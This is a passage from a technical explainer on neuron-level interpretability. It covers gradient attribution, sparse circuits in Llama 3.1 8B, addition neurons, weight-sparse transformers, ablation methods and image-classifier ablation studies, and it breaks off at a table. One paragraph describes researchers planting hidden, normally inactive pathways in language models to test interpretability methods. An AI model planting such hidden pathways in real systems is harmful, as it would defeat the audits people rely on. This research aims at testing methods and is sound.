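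A neuron can also affect a later one through other neurons in the layers between them. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 14,000 MLP neurons, so there are roughly 200 million pairs between any two layers, far too many to examine one by one. Researchers therefore usually start from one input, or one kind of input, and estimate which neurons and connections matter for it.

### Attribution with gradients

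The simplest estimate multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

attribution = activation × gradient

In the small example at the start, the third input had an activation of 0.6 and a gradient of 1.01. Its attribution is their product, 0.606, which equals the amount the sum would fall if that input were zero. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the attribution of every neuron at once, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each neuron.

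To compare two inputs, such as a singular and a plural sentence, researchers replace the neuron's activation with the difference between its activations on the two inputs.

The estimate is exact only if the gradient is constant between the actual activation and the baseline. For example, suppose the output equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At an activation of 3, the gradient is 0, so the attribution is 0, even though setting the neuron to zero would lower the output by 1.

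Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over steps between the baseline and the actual activation. With ten steps, the activations are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3. The gradient is 1 at the first three steps and 0 at the other seven, so the estimate is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, compared with a true effect of 1. More steps would improve the estimate, but each requires another backward pass, and the method can be noisy on deep models.

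RelP needs only one backward pass. It runs the model normally, then computes gradients while holding constant the divisor in the normalization, the factor σ(z) in SiLU, and the weights that set how much attention copies from each token. With these fixed, the model is linear except where it multiplies two quantities, such as the gate and up sums. If those are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but activation times gradient would credit each with 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradients at such points, so each gets 3 and the total is 6.

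Because RelP holds these quantities constant, it underestimates the effect of a neuron that matters mainly by changing which tokens attention copies from. Its scores therefore need checking by intervention on the real model.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* made that check on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using a standard test of subject-verb agreement. "The parents" should continue with "are", and "The parent" with "is". Harder sentences put another noun in the way, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have" rather than "has". The test has four such sentence patterns, and for each one the researchers did the following:

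1. Take 300 pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Compute every neuron's attribution to the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, and average it over the pairs.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest attributions and replace the activations of all the others with their averages.
4. Measure on 40 new pairs how much of the logit difference survives. This is the circuit's faithfulness, and a score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

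They also ablated only the chosen neurons, to check that the logit difference then disappeared.

Earlier studies had found that neuron circuits had to be much larger than circuits of autoencoder features. The researchers closed much of this gap by using MLP activations instead of MLP outputs, which gave the hundredfold reduction already mentioned. They then closed the rest by using RelP instead of integrated gradients, which they had run with ten backward passes.

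With both changes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. That is roughly one in 2,000 of the approximately 450,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The count treats one neuron at two different tokens as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. The supplementary results for two Gemma models are similar. RelP also found smaller circuits when it used only the original sentences to compute attributions, without the singular or plural counterparts. This matters in practice because most real text does not come in such pairs.

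The experimenters ablated only MLP neurons and left attention intact, so the result does not show that 200 neurons handle subject-verb agreement alone. Attention must contribute whenever other words separate the subject from the verb. The result is also limited to sentences that follow fixed patterns and a score that compares just two verb forms.

The connections between neurons were much less sparse. The researchers kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions and scored each connection by multiplying the source neuron's activation by the gradient of the target neuron with respect to that activation, then scaling the result by how much the target contributed to the output. If a target has an activation of 2 and an attribution of 0.8, and a source supplies 0.5 of that 2, then (0.5 / 2) × 0.8 = 0.2 of the output flows through that connection.

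A source can affect a target directly or through neurons in between. The researchers tested both versions and got better circuits by counting only direct effects, but they still needed about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness. The paper reports this as 10% of the candidates, although it also gives the maximum number of candidates as 500,000, which would make it 20%. A person could not read 100,000 connections, though they could look through 200 neurons in a day or two.

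### From Dallas to Austin

The same paper traced how a model answers the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to Austin. An earlier study of another model had found features for these steps using cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. The new experiment tested whether the steps could also be found in ordinary neurons.

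The researchers used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and a set of 50 such questions. For the Dallas question, they excluded 12 neurons by hand and kept every other neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total for the five most likely next tokens, which left 257. They chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

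To test these labels, they multiplied the activations in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with capitals of other states.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a strong effect by itself. Its description was the word "is" in text about state capitals. Changing its activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

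These interventions are good evidence that small groups of neurons carry separate steps of the reasoning. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and they chose a constant for each group from a wide range. The diagram does not explain the other 234 neurons, which also had high attributions. Changing the "state" group did not confirm its label, since the top answer stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

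### Neurons that add numbers

Feucht and colleagues describe more exactly how neurons in Llama 3.1 8B combine. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so one way to answer is to add 6 and 8, get 14, and convert 14 to February.

To test whether the model works this way, researchers trained a search to find the directions in the token's list that carry the answer, meaning that copying values along them from one question's run into another's changes the answer as expected. When they copied values from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the question about August into an unrelated sum made it answer 14. When the model got a month wrong, as with twenty months after October, it had still computed the right sum in 63% of the interventions.

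The addition seemed to happen in the MLP of layer 18. For each neuron there, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of the length of its output weights lay within the directions that carry the sum. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, passed their threshold of 0.4. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other MLP neurons in the layer to zero instead reduced it only to 86%.

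The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group works like a clock with a different number of hours. The groups have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A group with period T represents a sum n as the angle 360° × n/T, ignoring complete turns. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angles for four of the groups are:

| Period | 22 counted on that clock | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 2 | 72° |
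| 20 | 2 | 36° |

The neurons in a group compute the angle together, so no single neuron needs to. Each neuron's output weights form an arrow in the plane of its clock, and its activation stretches, shrinks or reverses the arrow. The group's arrows add up to one that points approximately to the correct angle. A description of one neuron, such as "fires when the sum is near 2, 12 or 22", would be accurate but would not explain how the group represents the sum.

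Some neurons combine the two numbers through their two sets of input weights. In questions about hours, the gate sum of one period-5 neuron is large when the starting time is a multiple of 5, and its up sum is large when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron multiplies the two sums, so it responds strongly only when both conditions hold. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that responds to one number and another that responds to the other. In ordinary addition, both sums respond to both numbers.

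The short periods help separate neighbouring numbers. A clock with period 100 gives each number below 100 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 180° on the clock with period 2. Two neurons in layer 18 supply the period-2 signal, which marks whether a number is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues set just those two neurons to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

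Most of the drop from 95% to 86% comes from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. For one stage of the calculation, Feucht and colleagues explain what each group of neurons contributes and why the contributions add up to the right sum. They did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February, and they studied only Llama 3.1 8B and only questions that count forwards.

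### Models trained to have few connections

Ordinary networks have so many connections because nothing in their training favors removing any. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models with a limit on the number of nonzero weights. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and they gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the token's list.

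The researchers trained the sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss while everything outside it stayed at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those found by the same search in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on its training text. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

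The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where a positive value produces a double mark and a negative value a single one. The circuit's two neurons and attention channels have 41 connections, so it might be possible to find the nine without knowing the task in advance. The main components of a circuit that counts brackets have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues thought this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

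In the bracket circuit, the model decides whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket in 20 tokens. This led to the prediction that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. They may use the same method, although different methods can fail on the same inputs.

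Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

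One possible way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to accompany an existing dense model, with learned maps that translate between their activations at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a small dense model with four layers.

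A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But sparsity does not remove polysemantic neurons. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks. They suggest that wider models might fix this, or that a small amount of superposition may be useful to a network.

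## How neurons are removed and what removal measures

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by holding everything else in the model at its average activation. Most claims about circuits depend on some such form of removal, and researchers have removed neurons since the 1980s, at first partly to make networks smaller. Mozer and Smolensky (1989), in *Skeletonization*, wanted to know which units a trained network could do without. They defined the relevance of unit i as

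ρᵢ = (error without unit i) − (error with unit i)

where the error covers the whole training set. If the relevance is zero, the network does equally well without the unit.

Mozer and Smolensky explained why the size of a unit's outgoing weights is a poor substitute for this measure. The effects of large weights can cancel out. The receiving units may already be close to their maximum, so more input hardly changes them. The unit's activation may also barely vary, so a constant could replace it.

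Measuring relevance directly takes a full pass through the training set for every unit. To avoid this, they imagined a gate αᵢ that multiplies the unit's activation. The unit is intact when the gate is 1 and absent when it is 0. They then estimated the relevance from the slope of the error E at the intact end:

ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, at αᵢ = 1

If the error falls by 0.002 as the gate goes from 0.99 to 1, the slope is −0.2 and the estimated relevance is 0.2. This slope equals the unit's activation times the gradient of the error with respect to that activation, so the estimate is an early version of activation-times-gradient attribution. Both can be inaccurate when the slope is not constant.

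In one small test, a network had four inputs but needed only the first. Its measured relevance was 5.36 and its estimated relevance was 0.46. The other three inputs had negligible relevance by either method. The estimated relevance was therefore highest for the right input, but it was too small by a factor of almost 12.

The choice of error function also affects relevance estimates. Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks on squared error but used absolute error to estimate relevance. If the target is 1 and the output is 0.99, the slope of the squared error with respect to the output is only 0.02 in size, while the slope of the absolute error is 1. One of their networks had a hidden unit for a rule that covered 15 of 16 cases and another for the single exception. With absolute error, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule and 0.17 for the exception. With squared error, they were 0.029 and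 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception first because the network had learned it last and had more error left on that case.

### What to put in the neuron's place

Later layers still expect a number from a neuron after its removal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual choices, which answer different questions:

- Zero shows what the network does when the neuron is silent. This is a familiar state for a ReLU neuron that is usually off. For a neuron whose activation is always near 10, zero is an extreme value that later layers have never received.
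- The average shows whether the neuron's variation from input to input matters, since its usual level stays in place. But the average may itself be unfamiliar. A neuron that is always either 0 or 10 might have an average of 1.
- The activation on another input shows what happens when the neuron's signal belongs to the wrong input. Resample ablation picks that input at random. Counterfactual ablation picks one that differs only in the property of interest, such as the names in a sentence, and so tests whether the neuron carries that property. In both cases the value is one that the neuron really takes, but it may conflict with the other neurons' activations.
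- An optimized constant shows how well the rest of the network could do with no information from the neuron. Li and Janson call this optimal ablation.

The optimized constant is

a* = arg min over a of the average of L(M(x; a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x; a) is its output with the neuron fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. Li and Janson start with a at the neuron's average value and improve it by gradient descent.

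Replacing a neuron's activation can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes later layers treat the input as a different one, or in a way they never treated any training input. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the network relied on the neuron.

Two invented neurons show how much the choice can matter. Neuron P's activation, a, is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, and the model's output is min(1, a). Neuron Q's activation, also called a, is 10 on half the inputs and 12 on the other half, and the output is a. The table gives the average squared change in the output.

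| Replacement | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.10 | 122 |
| Average (1 for P, 11 for Q) | 0.90 | 1 |
| Activation on a random input | 0.18 | 2 |
| Optimized constant (0.1 for P, 11 for Q) | 0.09 | 1 |

Zero is almost the best choice for P but by far the worst for Q. The average is the worst for P because it turns the output fully on for every input.

No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower loss than the optimized constant. A randomly drawn replacement gives an average of the losses from different constants, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Any loss above that of the optimized constant is therefore entirely due to spoofing. For P, spoofing accounts for 0.81 of the 0.90 caused by using the average value as the replacement.

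The effect of spoofing is also large in practice. Li and Janson removed attention heads and whole MLP blocks from GPT-2 small, one at a time, while it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, replacing its output with the optimized constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using its average and 17.7% as much as using its activation on a random input. Ranking the components by damage under the optimized constant also gave nearly the same order as counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero. The experiment did not test single neurons, so these figures may not apply to them.

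The optimized constant can activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. It also depends on the task, so researchers have to fit it again for each one. And if every possible value of a component gives later layers specific information about the input, some spoofing will remain.

Another remedy is to train the network with dropout, which sets random neurons to zero at each step, so zero becomes a common value during training. But Li and Janson point out that dropout tends to spread the same computation over many neurons, which makes any one of them harder to study by removal. This remedy also doesn't help with models that have already been trained.

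### Combinations that never occur

Replacing a neuron's activation with an ordinary value for that neuron can still produce a combination of activations that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose the activations of two neurons, measured from their averages, always lie inside a circle of radius 1. On one input they are (1, 0), and on another they are (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's activation from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes.

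Whether this matters depends on the later layers. If the change doesn't affect their outputs, it is harmless. But suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5). Inside the circle, a + b is at most about 1.41, so this neuron outputs zero on every real input. At (1, 1), it outputs 0.5. The intervention has activated a neuron that is inactive on all real inputs, and any change in the model's output might come from that neuron.

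Li and Janson argue that some departure from normal states is almost unavoidable. Each activation in a layer can usually be predicted closely from the others, so changing one alone nearly always creates a combination that doesn't normally occur. The practical problem is to find out which departures are misleading.

Distance from normal states is a poor guide. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them. The interventions changed a token's list of numbers to change the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she".

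Liu and Chen then tested whether successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway lay further from normal states than genuine successes did. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen planted-pathway success was further away than a randomly chosen genuine one, where 0.5 is chance level. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures gave probabilities between 0.21 and 0.46, so the planted-pathway successes were, if anything, closer to normal states.

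A better test limits every later neuron to the range of values it takes on real inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect remains. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. It scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in its range and only their combination was abnormal.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task, but only when Liu and Chen deliberately kept the search away from the genuine signal. Their test can also miss abnormal combinations, so the low figures don't rule out the problem. Most of these interventions were more elaborate than silencing a neuron, but silencing can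 produce abnormal combinations in the same way.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Experimenters can remove a neuron to test whether a behaviour needs it, or remove all the others to test whether that neuron is enough to produce the behaviour. For groups of neurons, let N be the set of all neurons under study, C a proposed circuit within it, N∖C the neurons outside the circuit, and ∅ the empty set. Let f(S) be the model's average score when the neurons in S keep their activations and the experimenter ablates the rest of N. The score could be, for example, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

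- C is sufficient if f(C) is close to f(N).
- C is necessary if f(N∖C) is close to f(∅).

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* turns these into two ratios:

faithfulness = [f(C) − f(∅)] / [f(N) − f(∅)]

completeness = [f(N∖C) − f(∅)] / [f(N) − f(∅)]

Suppose the intact model scores 5, the model with every neuron ablated scores 1, the circuit alone scores 4.6, and the model without the circuit scores 1.2. The faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9, and the completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. "Completeness" is a confusing name because a low score is good and means that little of the behaviour survives outside the circuit.

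Both ratios use averages over inputs, which can hide errors. If the intact model scores 5 on each of two sentences and the circuit scores 8 on one and 2 on the other, the faithfulness is 1, even though the circuit's score is off by 3 on each sentence.

A group of inputs can be sufficient without being necessary, because the network may be able to learn to use another group instead. In another of Mozer and Smolensky's tests, a network sorted pictures of trains using seven input features, and either of two pairs of features was enough. Their procedure removed the least relevant input, retrained the network and repeated this until two inputs remained. It ended with one of the two pairs in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would have done so 9.5% of the time.

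A single component can also be sufficient without being necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealized model that copying in one component's activation can flip a decision even when ablating any one component cannot. Without further assumptions, the size of one effect does not limit the size of the other.

### Measuring an interaction

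Two neurons interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. With f now standing for the output or score under each condition, the interaction is

I = f(both present) − f(first removed) − f(second removed) + f(both removed)

Take two neurons with activations a and b, both equal to 1, and remove a neuron by setting it to zero. Three simple outputs give three different results:

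| Output | Both present | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The two neurons don't interact in the sum. The second output needs both neurons, so removing either does as much damage as removing both. The third needs only one of them, so removing a single neuron does no damage and doesn't reveal the redundancy. In general, the drop from removing both neurons is the sum of the separate drops minus I.

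*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these arrangements ADDER, AND and OR gates, and shows that common ways of searching for circuits miss some of them. A search that starts from the intact model and damages one connection at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate but can miss those of an OR gate, because the other input is enough on its own. A search that starts from a damaged run and restores one connection at a time finds both inputs of an OR gate but can miss those of an AND gate. The smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour contains both inputs of every AND gate but only one input of every OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains one input of every AND gate and both inputs of every OR gate.

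The interaction depends on the replacement value as well as on the neurons. Suppose both neurons have an average of 0.5, and the experimenter replaces them with that average instead of zero. For ReLU(a + b − 1), the four scores become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the interaction is 0 and the AND gate looks like a sum. For min(1, a + b), all four scores are 1, so neither neuron seems to matter.

Two signals can also have a negative interaction because they suppress each other, even if they are not redundant. In the simplified dog-head circuit, ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l), the two signals suppress each other and neither can replace the other. When both are at 1, removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1, and removing both leaves it at 0, so I = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

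The choice of score can also create an interaction. Suppose a classifier is right whenever its margin is above zero, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Two neurons each add 2 to the margin, which is 3 when both are present. Removing one leaves 1, and removing both leaves −1. Measured by the margin, the interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = 0, so the neurons are additive. Measured by accuracy on this image, the result is 1 with both neurons present, 1 with either one removed, and 0 with both removed. The interaction is then −1, as if the neurons were duplicates. If the margin started at 1 instead, the interaction in accuracy would be +1, as if the network needed both neurons.

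This makes it harder to interpret an experiment by Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a small network, with 20 units in its first hidden layer, to recognize handwritten digits. They then removed those units one at a time and in pairs by setting each unit's incoming weights to zero. Because the network had no biases (constants added to the weighted sums), this is the same as setting the unit's activation to zero.

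Removing some pairs of units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone. In one case, the network misread more than half of the sixes after losing both units, although it had read them correctly after losing either one. Meyes and colleagues concluded that the two units held redundant information.

Removing units sometimes improved accuracy. Accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 3.14 percentage points with unit 5 removed, by 0.45 points with unit 10 removed, and by 5.16 points with both removed. The intact network's accuracy cancels out of the formula, leaving an interaction of 5.16 − 3.14 − 0.45 = +1.57 points. The interaction is positive because these units were causing mistakes. If either unit is enough to make the network misread an image, the network reads it correctly only when both are removed.

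But two additive units could produce the same result. If an image has a margin of −3 and each unit lowers the margin by 2, removing one leaves −1, which is still wrong, and removing both leaves +1, which is correct. Accuracy cannot distinguish this from redundancy, but the change in the margin could. The effect is also small. The standard test set has 892 fives, so 1.57 points is 14 images, and the result comes from one of 190 possible pairs in one network. The same removal strongly reduced accuracy on some other digits.

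### The microprocessor objection

Even when removing a part has a large and reliable effect, we may learn little about what the part does. Jonas and Kording (2017) made this case in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the results are easy to check.

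The simulated chip had 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording disabled them one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games.

These 385 transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs as it starts and another does not. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some of them are *Donkey Kong* transistors, a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". A part whose removal stops a behaviour may do something much more general, and its importance for one game may not carry over to a fourth. Similarly, a neuron whose removal stops a model from naming capitals may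 not be specific to capitals.

Jonas and Kording themselves suggest studying a narrower behaviour. Starting a video game uses much of the chip, and they think damaging the chip would have been more informative if it had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Researchers can easily study a narrow behaviour in a language model, as in the tests of subject-verb agreement. They also need a control task, because removing a part that the whole model depends on will affect the narrow behaviour too. In the study of Sudoku-style boards, the second cell was the control.

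Another reply is that researchers can replace a signal as well as destroy it. When Feucht and colleagues copied in values from the sum 6 + 8, the model tended to answer "February", which general damage would be very unlikely to cause. This result is much better evidence of function than a game that fails to start, though Liu and Chen's planted pathways show that even the expected answer can come from the wrong mechanism.

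Barrett and colleagues emphasize that researchers have full access to artificial networks, but this helps answer the objection only if they use that access for more informative experiments. Jonas and Kording also had the chip's complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor, and their analyses still fell well short of explaining the chip.

Jonas and Kording urge caution in generalizing from processors to brains, and the same caution applies to artificial neural networks. Almost half of the chip's transistors were individually essential to all three games, whereas trained networks often have spare capacity. Mozer and Smolensky were surprised to find that their networks often still met the performance target after losing a hidden unit, with no retraining. Removal can still implicate a part that merely supports the computation. When a network has redundant parts, removal can also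 miss a part that performs the computation, because a duplicate takes over.

The most useful response may be to test the methods on systems whose workings are already known, as Jonas and Kording recommend for neuroscience. Some interpretability researchers now compile a known program directly into a transformer's weights, others build partly artificial models with known circuits, and Liu and Chen add known pathways to models that someone else has trained. Such tests can reveal that a method fails, as the distance measures did. Passing them is weaker evidence that a method works, because training may produce messier mechanisms than the ones researchers think to plant.

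## Removing neurons from image networks

In 2018, two groups removed single neurons from image classifiers and drew nearly opposite conclusions about how much interpretable neurons matter. Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that interpretable neurons, such as "cat neurons", matter no more to a network than neurons with no obvious meaning. Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that such neurons are crucial for recognizing particular classes. The two groups' measurements hardly conflict. They disagreed mostly about what makes a neuron important, and partly about what makes it interpretable.

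### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues used class selectivity to identify neurons that are easy to interpret. For each unit, they averaged its activation over the test images of each class and called the class with the highest average the preferred class. The index is

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its preferred class, and μ_rest is its mean over all other classes. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 6 on cats, 2 on dogs, 1 on cars and 0 on ships. Then μ_rest is 1, and the selectivity is (6 − 1)/(6 + 1), or 0.71. A unit with the same mean for every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

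A unit with a low selectivity score can still be informative. For example, a unit with a mean activation of 3 on each of five kinds of animal and 1 on each of five kinds of vehicle could separate animals from vehicles perfectly, but its selectivity is only 0.23. Morcos and colleagues knew that the index could miss such units, so they repeated their tests with mutual information, which measures how much an activation reveals about the class, and got similar results.

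The index also depends on the number of classes. A unit that responds equally to two classes and to nothing else scores 0.80 with ten classes and 0.99 with 365.

### Little relation to overall performance

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: a small one with two hidden layers for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

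In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, or almost no relation. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others. The researchers warned that studying the most selective units, or generating the inputs that activate them most, might be misleading. They measured selectivity only for classes and noted that the result might not hold for features such as fur or wheels.

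Their other main finding was that networks that memorize more are more sensitive to losing units. They shuffled some of the training labels, so the network could learn those images only by memorizing them, and then removed more and more units in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy on their training images sooner than networks trained on correct labels. A memorizing network probably uses more of its capacity, so a randomly removed unit is more likely to be one it needs.

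The same pattern appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five most accurate on new images withstood removals better than the five least accurate. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. These results suggest that this robustness could be used to estimate how well a network generalizes when no test images are set aside, though Morcos and colleagues had tried this only on simple datasets.

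Dropout protected networks against removals only up to the share of units it had silenced during training. Beyond that share, networks that had memorized random labels deteriorated much faster than the others. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, made networks more robust to removals and their units less selective. This was one reason to suspect that selective units might be harmful.

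### Large losses in single classes

Zhou and colleagues removed units from AlexNet and ResNet-18, which they had trained on ImageNet or on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer activates on beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on scenes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. Removing a unit that activates on waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in this layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

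Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such losses. Each of the 365 classes has the same number of test images, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes for each class. Even losing all accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points.

A specialized unit will usually seem unimportant if judged by overall accuracy. In a made-up example, removing unit A lowers accuracy on one class by 30 points and leaves the others unchanged, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on every class by half a point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points without A and by 0.5 points without B, so B seems six times as important, although removing it barely affects any single class. Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as in the DeepMind study, but more damage to the worst-affected class.

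Researchers disagree about how strong the second relation is. Zhou and colleagues described it as particularly strong for class selectivity. Barrett and colleagues, who included two of the DeepMind researchers, reported a rank correlation with a magnitude of about 0.22 and called it relatively weak. At that magnitude, one ranking accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant for every class.

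Looking only at the worst-hit class also exaggerates the damage. Suppose that no class depends on a unit, and that removing it makes the network newly wrong on a random 5% of images and newly right on another 5%. With 200 test images per class, the worst-hit of 365 classes would still typically seem to lose 6 to 7 points. Chance could therefore account for some of the drops just above 10 points, but hardly for losses of 23 or 50.

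As a control, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's activations and removed one of the resulting directions. This reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing a single unit did. Chance affects both measurements, so the difference suggests that the units are specialized.

They could also predict, to some extent, which class would be most affected by removing a unit. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. The classifier identified the worst-hit class for 38.7% of units when it used how well each unit matched various visual concepts, and for 38.1% when it used class selectivity instead. If all the classes were equally likely, guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time.

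The studies may disagree partly because they tested different networks. The DeepMind group's convolutional networks used batch normalization, which the standard AlexNet lacks. When Zhou and colleagues added it, removing units did less damage to single classes. Adding dropout to the last convolutional layer reduced the damage much more and left fewer units that matched a concept. Training therefore partly determines how much a network depends on particular units.

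### The ski resort experiment

Bau and colleagues tested single classes more carefully, using the VGG-16 scene classifier whose units they had named through network dissection. For each class, they measured the network's balanced accuracy at distinguishing images of that class from all others. Guessing would score 50%. They ranked the units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered this accuracy on the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on held-out images, so that chance effects in the ranking wouldn't be counted as damage.

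For ski resorts, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four of the 512 units lowered the score from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the effect of removing more.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
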